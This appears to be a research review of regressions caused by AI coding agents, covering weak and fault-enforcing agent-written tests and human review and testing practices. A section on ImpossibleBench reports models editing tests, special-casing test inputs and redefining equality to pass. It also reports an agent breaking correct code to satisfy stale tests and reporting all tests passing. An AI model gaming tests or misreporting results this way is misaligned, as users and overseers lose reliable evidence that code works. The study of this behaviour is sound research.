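Agents seldom go back and fix what they break. Of the tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 14% to 33% passed again, depending on the model, and most of these repairs came within one or two requests. Nobody had asked the agents for repairs, and usually no visible test revealed the fault. Agents repair more when someone tells them that the work failed. Without being told, they got every test passing again in 360 of the 1,697 chains that had gone wrong.

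### Is agent code harder to build on?

These results don't show whether agents also write code that is harder to work with even when it has no known faults. Programmers call this problem technical debt, where a quick solution works now but makes later changes slower or riskier. Repairing faults should be enough to keep a project healthy if they are the main problem, but if the code itself is hard to work with, a team would have to rewrite code that passes every test.

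Pan and colleagues designed their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, to separate the two. It contains 100 series of three changes each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. The instructions, model and hidden tests are the same both times, so a consistent difference in results must come from the starting code. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

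The agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they built on their own code. When all the tests from earlier changes also had to pass, building on their own code lowered their success rate from 33.6% to 19.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, because on the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the runs that would go on to use the agent's own code did 1.8 points better. But part of the 14.0-point drop comes from how success is defined, since an old failure counts against every later change until somebody repairs it.

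Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's code passed the earlier tests at the start of the task:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Change in new tasks completed | Change when earlier tests must also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

The disadvantage appeared mainly where the agent had inherited failures. In 28% of those cases, it had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so it inherited missing work rather than badly written code. Where the earlier tests passed, neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The result didn't change when Pan and colleagues excluded the few tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved.

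Cuadron and Gupta reached a similar result with longer series and more models. They let each model retry its requests until the code passed the hidden tests, then compared its success on the next request when it started from that code and when it started from the developers' code. Across eleven models, success on the agent's code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher and averaged 1 point lower. Three models had a clear disadvantage of 3 to 4 points. The comparison leaves out 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, because the agent never produced a passing series of changes for them.

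*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence from an experiment called CodeThread. The researchers removed the contents of selected functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests and did not already solve the next task. An agent then attempted that task on both the rewritten code and the human original. It did worse on the agent's code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does.

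Changes to how a function checks its input or handles errors helped predict which tasks failed only on the agent's version. For example, an agent might silently substitute a default value where the original code would stop with an error. When the agent had made a change of this kind, the odds that the human version was the one to succeed were 1.83 times as high. Common measures of code quality, such as length and complexity, did not explain which tasks failed only on the agent's version.

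Such differences are much like regressions that the existing tests did not cover. To that extent, CodeThread and SWE-Maintain agree that hidden changes in behavior are what hurt later work, and disagree only about whether passing the tests is enough to rule them out. But these changes explain only part of CodeThread's result. An AI judge examined 262 tasks that failed only on the agent's code. It traced 20.6% of the failures to a difference in behavior and found no connection in 74.4%.

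The results also differ less than the conclusions do. In SWE-Maintain, the margin of error for the 1.4-point drop on code that passed its tests includes a drop as large as 4.0 points, about the size of CodeThread's average drop for bug fixes. SWE-Maintain's tasks are small, with a median of 17 changed lines, and CodeThread found its larger drops on bigger kinds of change. Patel and colleagues also used older models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and ran each task only once. Some of their results are based on very few tasks, such as GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on one benchmark, which comes from 16 tasks.

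One case in SWE-Maintain shows how code can pass its tests and still cause trouble later. An agent had to make parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules, work with Python 3, which no longer includes some names the library used. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file. The agent changed only the places the task required, and its version passed the tests for that task and the next. Code from later in the project's history then used the old names elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests failed on an unrelated task. The comparison favors the developers, because their colleagues wrote the later code to fit their solution. Still, repairing only the tested places is a weakness, and no test available at the time would have exposed it.

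Coding agents also differ in the code they write. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents and from people. Claude Code wrote the most deeply nested code, and the typical change from Codex, Devin or a human contained no comments. No agent was best on all four measures, though CodeThread gives reason to doubt that such measures predict trouble for the next change.

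The three experiments suggest that unrepaired faults are the larger problem, and that code which passes its tests causes a smaller one, which varies with the model and the task. All three experiments measure how well an agent builds on the code. Patel and colleagues left out human programmers because recruiting enough of them was impractical, so it remains unknown how hard people find it to build on agent code.

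### Late features in a large program

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a project from early 2026 that is much larger than the typical program in these experiments. He used 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, at a cost of just under $20,000.

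Each session started in a fresh environment with no memory of the earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the project's state. He also supplied extensive tests because he expected the agents to solve the wrong problem if the tests were poor. Even so, near the end of the project, the agents began to break existing functions often when they added features. He responded with a continuous integration system and stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking existing code.

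The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing functionality. Carlini counts this among the signs that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. He gives no regression rate, and some of the breakage may have come from 16 agents changing the same code at once. Automated checks can keep a faulty change out of the shared code, but an agent must then find a way to add the feature without breaking anything, which Opus 4.6 often could not do.

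## Why tests written by agents miss the breakage

Automated checks can block a faulty change only if some test fails on it. Coding agents write tests as well as code, but they often miss their own regressions because their tests pass on the faulty code. A test may record the faulty result as the correct one, use only inputs that don't trigger the fault, or run the code without checking its output.

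### Tests that copy the fault

In the invoicing program, the agent's rewrite changed the total for three items at 0.99 from 3.57 to 3.56. Suppose the agent now adds a test for a three-line invoice and gets the expected total the easiest way, by running the new code and copying the result. The test expects 3.56 and passes. If someone later restores the old rounding, the program produces 3.57 and the test fails. That person then has to find out whether the code or the test is wrong.

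The oracle problem arises here too, because the code shows what the program does but not what it should do. When a programmer's new test fails, the programmer normally considers whether the code or the test is wrong. Tools that generate tests with a language model usually assume that the code is right, and they rewrite or discard any test that fails. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis describe this practice in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They cite an earlier experiment in which generating tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests caught from 25% to about 14%.

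A coding agent can also work out the expected result from the user's request. But if it misunderstands the request, the code and the test are wrong in the same way. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition may fix and test the function only for other lists, so the test passes and the bug remains. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it may overlook the empty list every time.

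### Faults planted in 145 pull requests

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often generated tests record a fault as correct behavior. They took 145 accepted pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, which are Python libraries for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They planted faults by making small edits to the functions each pull request had changed, such as replacing a plus with a minus, altering a constant or reversing a comparison. This produced 60,780 faulty versions, each with one fault.

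The researchers discarded every version that the project's existing tests caught, assuming that developers would not have accepted it. Some of the remaining versions might have behaved the same as the correct program, so the researchers kept only those for which a language model, shown both the correct and the faulty function, could write a test that told them apart within eight attempts. That left 17,538 faults that the existing tests missed but another test could catch.

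Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then wrote tests for the changed lines. It saw the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the difference between them, but never the correct version. It could run its test and revise it for up to six turns. This yielded 16,416 tests, which the researchers ran on both the faulty and the correct code and sorted into four classes:

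| Class | On faulty code | On correct code | Invoice example | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | three items, expects 3.57 | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | three items, expects 3.56 | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | two items, expects 2.38 | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | three items, expects 3.60 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

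Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones, depending on the project. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one generated test enforced a planted fault. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed the check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test recorded this error as the correct result. A reader would probably have wondered why the default settings were supposed to fail, but because the test passed, nobody had a reason to read it.

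Part of the imbalance arises because test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code. A fault-revealing test fails on faulty code by definition, so this rule removes every test that would have exposed a fault, however good the model is. Charoosaei and colleagues could count fault-revealing tests only because they kept the failing tests that an ordinary tool would have discarded. If they had applied the usual rule, only weak and fault-enforcing tests would have remained, and the fault-enforcing share would have risen to 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

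Keeping the failing tests would also create work. Of the tests that still failed on the faulty code after all the revisions, only 11% to 14% revealed a fault, while the rest failed on the correct code too. A developer who investigated every failure would find one planted fault for every seven to nine failing tests, and would need to know the intended behavior to recognize it.

### What happens to these tests later

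Charoosaei and colleagues examined whether later work on a project exposes fault-enforcing tests. They followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and its test through later pull requests, putting the same fault back into each new version of the code. They followed the median pair for four to nine months, depending on the project. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven tests began to detect their fault, after other changes had made the faulty code crash.

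High persistence is unsurprising, because a test's expected result stays the same until somebody edits it. The simulation also kept every fault in place, whereas users of a real program might have reported some of them. The developers' own tests later caught the fault for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

The researchers also simulated a project that keeps accepting faulty changes. They went through the later pull requests in order and added another fault and its test wherever they could, with up to 24 faults at once in the longest series. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a test enforcing them, while the projects' own tests demonstrably caught 14% to 30%. Charoosaei and colleagues call this a deliberately adverse stress test, so it doesn't estimate how quickly such tests build up in practice. The faults rarely interfered with each other, as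 additional faults made a test stop accepting its own fault in at most 0.4% of runs.

Planted faults are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Each is a single small edit, while an agent's regression may come from a misunderstanding that affects a whole rewrite, as with the invoice totals. The researchers found that many of the faults the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. They had also excluded faults that the model could not detect even when given the correct code. Both facts suggest that generated tests would reveal even fewer real faults. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best current models, and it had only the code to work from, while a coding agent also has the user's request. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to today's agents, but the problem with keeping only passing tests still does, because it doesn't depend on the model or the kind of fault.

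### How much a passing run shows

Cuadron and Gupta studied 55,487 submissions by ten models on BOBA-Bench. The agents ran tests before 97% of them. Of all submissions, 8.6% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run. That works out to a failure rate of roughly 9% for submissions without a passing run, so the rate was nearly the same with or without one. Of the silent misses, 59% came after a passing run.

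A passing test run is poor evidence that no faults remain, but running tests can still help, because agents usually repair the failures they find. The census counts only the faults left when agents submitted their work, so it can't show how many more there would have been without any testing.

A smaller sample from earlier runs contains 300 silent misses and 300 correct submissions by five models. The agents had run the project's whole visible test suite before 85% of the misses and 80% of the correct submissions. Their last test run had passed before 78% of the misses and 73% of the correct submissions, so a passing last run was slightly more common when the work was wrong, though the difference could be due to chance. In at least 43 of the misses, the agent submitted its work even though one of the tests that led to the failing grade had appeared in its own output and was still failing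 when the agent last mentioned it.

Even counting temporary tests, the agents had written a new test before only 22% of the misses and 10% of the correct submissions. Many passing runs therefore used the project's existing tests. On BOBA-Bench, those tests don't cover the features that agents break most often, which are the ones the agents added themselves.

Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' success rates rose by 4 to 5 points when they could see the developers' tests for earlier requests, which suggests that the missing tests matter a lot. Without those tests, the two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, failed about 5% to 7% of the next requests, so seeing the tests removed more than half of the failures. The agents never saw the tests for the request they were working on. The gain was about the same whether they built on their own code or the developers'.

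Not all of that gain is protection against regressions, but the gain is far larger than the difference associated with passing whatever tests the agent had available. The developers' tests recorded results that someone had intended and covered the features at risk.

### Inputs that the tests leave out

An agent can know the correct behavior and still choose test cases that don't check it. For example, it may know that the business rounds tax on each line, but test only one-line and two-line invoices whose totals would be the same if tax were rounded once on the whole invoice.

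*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measures how well agents choose what to test. It contains 165 open-source command-line programs, each with a description of its intended behavior, typically about 5,600 words long. An agent must write a complete test suite from the description alone. The suite is then run on the correct program and on an average of 74 faulty versions, each of which violates one requirement. A fault counts as caught only if a test fails on the faulty version and passes on the correct one. In a separate task, each model writes the program itself from the same description, and a large set of reference tests checks the result.

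| Model | Planted faults caught | Model's tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

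The better models wrote mostly correct programs and tests from the descriptions, but their tests missed about half or more of the faults. In one example, a search command was supposed to accept several files, but the faulty version ignored the second. Opus 5 caught the fault by testing the command with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it tested with only one.

Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct program to run, to check whether unclear descriptions were causing it to miss faults. The agent could then look up the right result for any input, which removed the oracle problem. The share of its tests that were correct rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults they caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The agent still didn't try the inputs that would have exposed the remaining faults.

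More reasoning effort helps somewhat. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 31.3% of the faults at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.5% at its highest, while the cost per program rose from $0.45 to $2.40. At its default setting, it wrote only about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain. Opus 5 wrote almost as many tests as the reference suites and still missed 44.5% of the faults. Pooling tests from different models added little. Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol together caught 59% of the faults, compared with 54% for Opus 5 alone, when the faults from all programs are counted together.

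The 55.5% figure doesn't estimate the share of real regressions that Opus 5's tests would catch. The researchers deliberately made the faults narrow, and for 73% of them, only one reference test catches the fault. Many real regressions break more than that and are easier to notice. The reference suites also don't show what a human tester would achieve, because a coding agent built them from each project's existing tests and working program, and the researchers selected only faults that those suites catch. On the other hand, the benchmark gives agents detailed descriptions that few projects have, which makes the task easier. On 30 programs with extensive documentation by their developers, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.5% of the faults with the benchmark's descriptions and only 4.0% with the developers' own.

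A test suite can raise many false alarms even when most of its tests are correct. If 96% of an agent's tests are right and a suite has 20 of them, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.96^20, or about 44%. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write suites from the instructions for single requests, and only 30% to 56% of the suites passed on the developers' correct code. Some did not run at all, so when such a suite fails, the cause is often an error in the suite rather than in the code.

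### Tests that run code without checking it

Teams often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. High coverage doesn't mean the tests check the results. In Charoosaei's experiment, 41% to 70% of the tests passed whether or not the planted fault was there, even though the model had written them specifically to cover the changed lines.

*TestSuiteBench* includes a program that generates setup scripts for command shells such as Zsh and Elvish. Its faulty version produced a Zsh script when the user asked for an Elvish one. Opus 5 tested the Elvish option but checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

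Some tests don't run the broken code. Programmers often replace a component with a mock, a simulated version that returns a fixed answer, to test the rest of the program separately. A test of the invoice page might use a mock that always returns 0.60 as the tax on three items. The page adds this to 2.97 and shows 3.57, and the test passes, although the real tax calculation now returns 0.59. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are more likely than other authors to add mocks in real projects. Its warning that this may leave real interactions unchecked is plausible, but a count of mocks doesn't show how many faults they hid.

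Agents also write test files mainly to see what the program does. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,000 attempts by six models at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Five of the models wrote enough test files to compare, and those files had more statements that print a value than assertions, which make a test fail if a condition is false. Printing can help an agent understand a program, but a test that only prints a total will still pass if the total later changes from 3.57 to 3.56.

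Writing more test files was not associated with fixing more bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 created test files in 83.6% of its attempts and solved 74.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 created them in only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. The researchers then gave four models instructions that either encouraged or discouraged writing test files. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. However, the agents could always run the projects' existing tests, and grading covered one bug fix at a time, so the experiment can't show whether keeping the new tests would have helped catch breakage from later changes.

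Tests written by agents may be as strict as tests written by people. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) analyzed more than 200,000 files and found about the same split between strong and weak assertions in both groups. The agents' tests were more often flaky, meaning that they pass on some runs and fail on others even though the code hasn't changed. This typically happens because of careless file handling or uncontrolled random numbers. Flaky tests make regressions harder to notice because people get used to ignoring failures. A strong assertion can also be wrong. For example, a test that requires a total of exactly 3.56 is strict even if the correct total is 3.57.

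### Changing the test or special-casing it

An agent can also pass a test by editing it, or by writing code that returns the expected answer only for the test's own inputs. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models do this by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions. Some tasks had a single wrong expected value, such as 5 where the instructions implied 4. Others had tests that required two different results for the same input. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had cheated.

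When the tests contained one wrong value, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real projects with many files, but only 2.9% of short algorithmic problems. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as returning the wrong value only for the input in the test, or redefining equality so that every comparison succeeded. A person who looked only at the test results would have seen a success each time.

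The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of these problems under the loosest wording and on 1% when told to stop and report any flawed test. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting it hand the task back to a person lowered the rate to 9%, but the same option helped much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

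When the researchers hid the tests, cheating almost disappeared, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them restored most of that performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but it did not stop special-casing. The BOBA-Bench comparison suggests that agents need to see tests to avoid regressions, but seeing them also lets agents write code that only serves to pass the tests.

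All these models date from 2025, and the rates cover only tasks that can't be done honestly, so they don't measure how often agents cheat on tasks they could complete. But real projects do contain tests that contradict the current requirements. In the lkml case on BOBA-Bench, Claude Fable 5 changed correct code to satisfy two out-of-date tests and reported that all 87 tests passed. There is no sign that it was trying to cheat, but as with cheating, the tests passed and the behavior was broken.

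### Training agents to write better tests

Agents can learn to write tests that catch more faults. Tao and colleagues used one agent to write a test from a bug report and a second, which could not change the test, to repair the code. Both ran on Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. If the repaired code failed the test, the second agent received the test output and tried again, up to five times.

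The quality of the tests determined whether they helped. On SWE-bench Verified, the repairing agent solved 61.2% of the tasks without tests from the other agent. With tests from the untrained Qwen model, it solved 57.3%, presumably because wrong tests led it to break correct repairs. With tests from the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 65.3%.

Tao and colleagues then trained the test writer, first on examples from a stronger model and then with rewards for the tests it wrote. A test earned a positive reward only if it failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' repair. The reward was higher if the test also accepted other correct repairs and rejected incorrect ones, which discouraged tests that were too narrow or too lenient. The share of tests that failed on the bug and passed on the developers' repair rose from 22.2% to 62.2%.

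With both agents trained, the pair solved 72.6% of the tasks, 11.4 points more than the original agent without tests. Most of this gain came from training the repairing agent, which solved 68.3% on its own. The trained test-writing agent added the other 4.3 points, with the help of extra computing time for writing tests and revising code. However, more than a third of its attempts still produced no test that could distinguish the buggy code from the developers' fix.

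The method also depends on a bug report, which is usually missing after a regression. Because the report establishes that the code is wrong, Tao's system can require every new test to fail on the existing code, the opposite of the rule that discards failing tests. When an agent has just added discount codes to the invoicing program, nobody has reported a fault, so a test that fails on the new version could mean a regression, an intended change or a mistake in the test. A test writer that works from the request would also concentrate on discount codes, while the fault is in the total of an ordinary three-line invoice.

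## How human effort is moving from reading code to trying the software

If an agent's tests pass on faulty code, someone else has to find the fault by reading the change or running the program. Many developers believe that people now read less code and run the program more. These changes don't necessarily happen together. A team may stop reading code without testing more, and so check less overall, or it may test more while still reading as much code as before.

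There is fairly good evidence that people now read a smaller share of code changes. The evidence that they test more comes from a few small observational studies and developers' accounts of their own work. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours the testing takes.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of review. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged (accepted into the shared code) per engineer. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

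The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%.

A smaller share of a larger total can still be more work. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it later had 310, and the percentages translate into roughly these numbers:

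| Review by people | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By this estimate, the number of pull requests that people reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to 211, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comments. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while the number of approvals without comments per reviewer roughly doubled.

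An approval without comments can mean that the reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong, or that they just clicked a button. He et al. have no record of how long people spent reading, so that time could have gone up or down.

After adjusting for size, AI-authored pull requests were just as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. Review probably became thinner because there was more to review overall, not because people paid less attention to the AI's work.

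The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. He et al. conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, not that the missing reviews would have found little, because these counts miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's bug reports, they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. A person or tool had to notice those faults, but the data don't cover testing time.

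The company also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so review may have changed less elsewhere.

### Review in open-source projects

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analyzed 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had any recorded participation by a person. It looks as if people had largely stopped reading agents' code. But the picture changes in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people:

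| In the same projects | By agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| With some human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed only by people, of those with a review | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that instruct an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, no matter who wrote them. The 61% without a review therefore mainly reflects which projects are in the larger set.

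However, people participated differently on agents' pull requests, where a quarter of their comments were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failing check. Not counting these instructions or commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 pull requests by agents and 74 per 100 pull requests by people. These counts still include remarks like "thanks" and "done". Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size of the changes, and reading a change without commenting leaves no record.

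These figures are a snapshot, so they can't show whether review is declining. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests to follow 400 individual reviewers over seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. They approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their own reviews and 42.4% of the time in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

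Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers who have approved a lot of good work stop looking closely. They point out that approval rates for people's pull requests in the same projects did not rise, and that the agents' pull requests did not get smaller. But the agents may have improved, and the study had no measure of code quality to rule this out. The researchers also argue that if reviewers simply trusted agents more, they would approve more often but inspect just as carefully, so comments would not decline. However, comments could also decline because the code got better, since equally careful reviewers would find less to comment on. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), finds the same rise in approvals, but it uses the same reviews by the same 400 reviewers, so it adds no independent evidence.

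The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show that reviewers read more slowly.

Some evidence suggests that people still put effort into reading agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on code written by people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 56% said they inspect the changed lines when they review an agent's code. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

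People therefore still read agents' code, but a smaller share of it, and they probably comment less on what they read. Their total review time may well have increased.

### What testing a change by hand involves

Trying the software, which might replace reading code, is an older practice than code review by pull request. Unmitigated Risk's *The Amnesia Cycle and Why AI Is Turning Developers Back Into Testers* is an essay by a former test manager who started in the early 1990s, when many companies had separate testing departments. Testers installed each new version, tried its features, put it into strange states, tested extreme values, wrote bug reports and tried to reproduce failures.

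The owner of the invoicing program has to do much the same after the agent reports that the discount codes are finished. Trying a discount code takes a minute, but looking for regressions takes longer because an owner who hasn't read the change must first guess what else it could have broken. The totals are an obvious candidate, but tax reports, refunds and printed invoices may also depend on the code that the agent rewrote.

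Next, the owner has to put the program into a state where the fault can appear. The rounding fault needs an invoice with at least three lines at 0.99. Other faults might need an overdue payment, a second user or a date at the end of the tax year. Then the owner runs the program and judges the result. Judging the result can be the hardest step, because a wrong total like 3.56 looks plausible.

If the owner notices the error, they need to tell the agent which invoice produced it, what total they expected and what total appeared. After the repair, the owner creates the same invoice again to check the total. The repair also changes the code, so the owner should recheck the discount codes and the other totals.

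Most of this testing finds no regressions. On BOBA-Bench, agents broke a passing test on about one request in forty. At that rate, if checking the old features took 15 minutes per request and revealed every regression, a tester would spend about ten hours to find one request that caused a regression. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers become less attentive after approving a lot of good code. If so, testers may too, although none of these studies examined this.

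### How people check an agent's work

The most direct evidence of a move from reading code to running the software comes from *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers observed 11 people, recruited mainly among students, who each programmed with two AI tools for 20 minutes. GitHub Copilot Chat answered questions and proposed changes that participants could apply themselves, while Cursor's agent edited the files directly. Each person used one tool on their own project and the other on an unfamiliar web application. The researchers used screen recordings to note when participants were writing to the AI, reading its output, reading code or using the running application.

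When participants used the chat assistant, they asked how the code worked and read it to check the changes, but with the agent they described how the application should behave and ran it to check the result. The same people used both tools, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the whole shift.

But 11 people is a small sample, and 20 minutes is a short session. The tasks also encouraged participants to look at the screen. For the unfamiliar application, they received screenshots of the finished feature instead of written requirements, and for their own projects, they had to define each feature so that anyone could see when it was complete. This was true for both tools, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them, but people may look at the screen less when they work on a database or a tax calculation. Checking that a new form works is much easier than searching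 the rest of a program for regressions.

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), an earlier observational study, found that developers using Cursor's agent spent more of their own effort on checking than on writing code. In 21 of 33 issues, they debugged or tested by hand, by running tests or reading the program's logs. After 23% of their requests to the agent, though, they watched it work and did no further checking.

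Scientists who write code also rely mainly on running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analyzed 527 researchers' descriptions of a task they had done with AI in 2025. Running the code was the most common check, mentioned in 52.8% of the descriptions, ahead of inspecting the output and reading the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. But formal testing and review were already uncommon in scientific programming, so these scientists may be checking the AI's code the way they always checked their own. Their confidence in their checks was not reliably related to which checks they described.

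An agent can also reduce how much people test. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar application. The types of user who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing the application themselves. They may have sensibly handed over the work or trusted checks that miss regressions. Ten people are too few to generalize from, but the result shows why people who read less code don't automatically test more.

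None of these studies compares the time people spent testing before and after they started using agents. They show that many people check agents' work by running it, which is consistent with an increase in testing but doesn't establish one.

### OpenAI's account of its testing capacity

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that testing became the main limit for an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Starting in August 2025, three engineers, and later seven, directed Codex, which produced about a million lines of code in five months. The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review them but didn't have to, and the team handed almost all the reviewing to agents.

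As the amount of code grew, Lopopolo writes, "our bottleneck became human QA capacity". QA, or quality assurance, can include reading code, but here it most likely means testing, since people were no longer required to review code and the team responded by giving Codex ways to test the application. Codex could start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it in a browser, take screenshots and search its logs. People continued to set priorities, turn users' feedback into requirements and, in Lopopolo's words, "validate outcomes".

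Testing could become the limit. The team merged an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. If an engineer had spent half an hour trying out each one, testing would have taken an hour and 45 minutes a day. The half hour is an assumption, because Lopopolo gives no figures for testing time.

He does give one for cleaning up poor code that the agents had written. This took the engineers every Friday, a fifth of their week, until they automated much of it. So even a team that had made review optional spent a lot of time on the code itself.

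This is the clearest case of people reading less code and testing becoming the bottleneck, but the account comes from a company experimenting with its own product. The team banned handwritten code, and the users were colleagues and a few outside testers who could tolerate breakages. A bank or a hospital could hardly test its software on its users this way.

### Why there are opinions but no hours

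Researchers know much more about code review than about manual testing because review leaves a record. GitHub stores who approved a change, when, and what they wrote. A developer who opens the application, clicks around for ten minutes and sees nothing wrong usually leaves no record.

Working with several agents makes time even harder to measure. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment on how much AI speeds up developers and found its time measurements unreliable for people who used several agents at once. A developer may test one change while two agents work on others, so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer measures the effort it took.

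Asking developers how much time they spend testing is not a good substitute for measuring it. Schutz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. People may misjudge their testing time just as badly.

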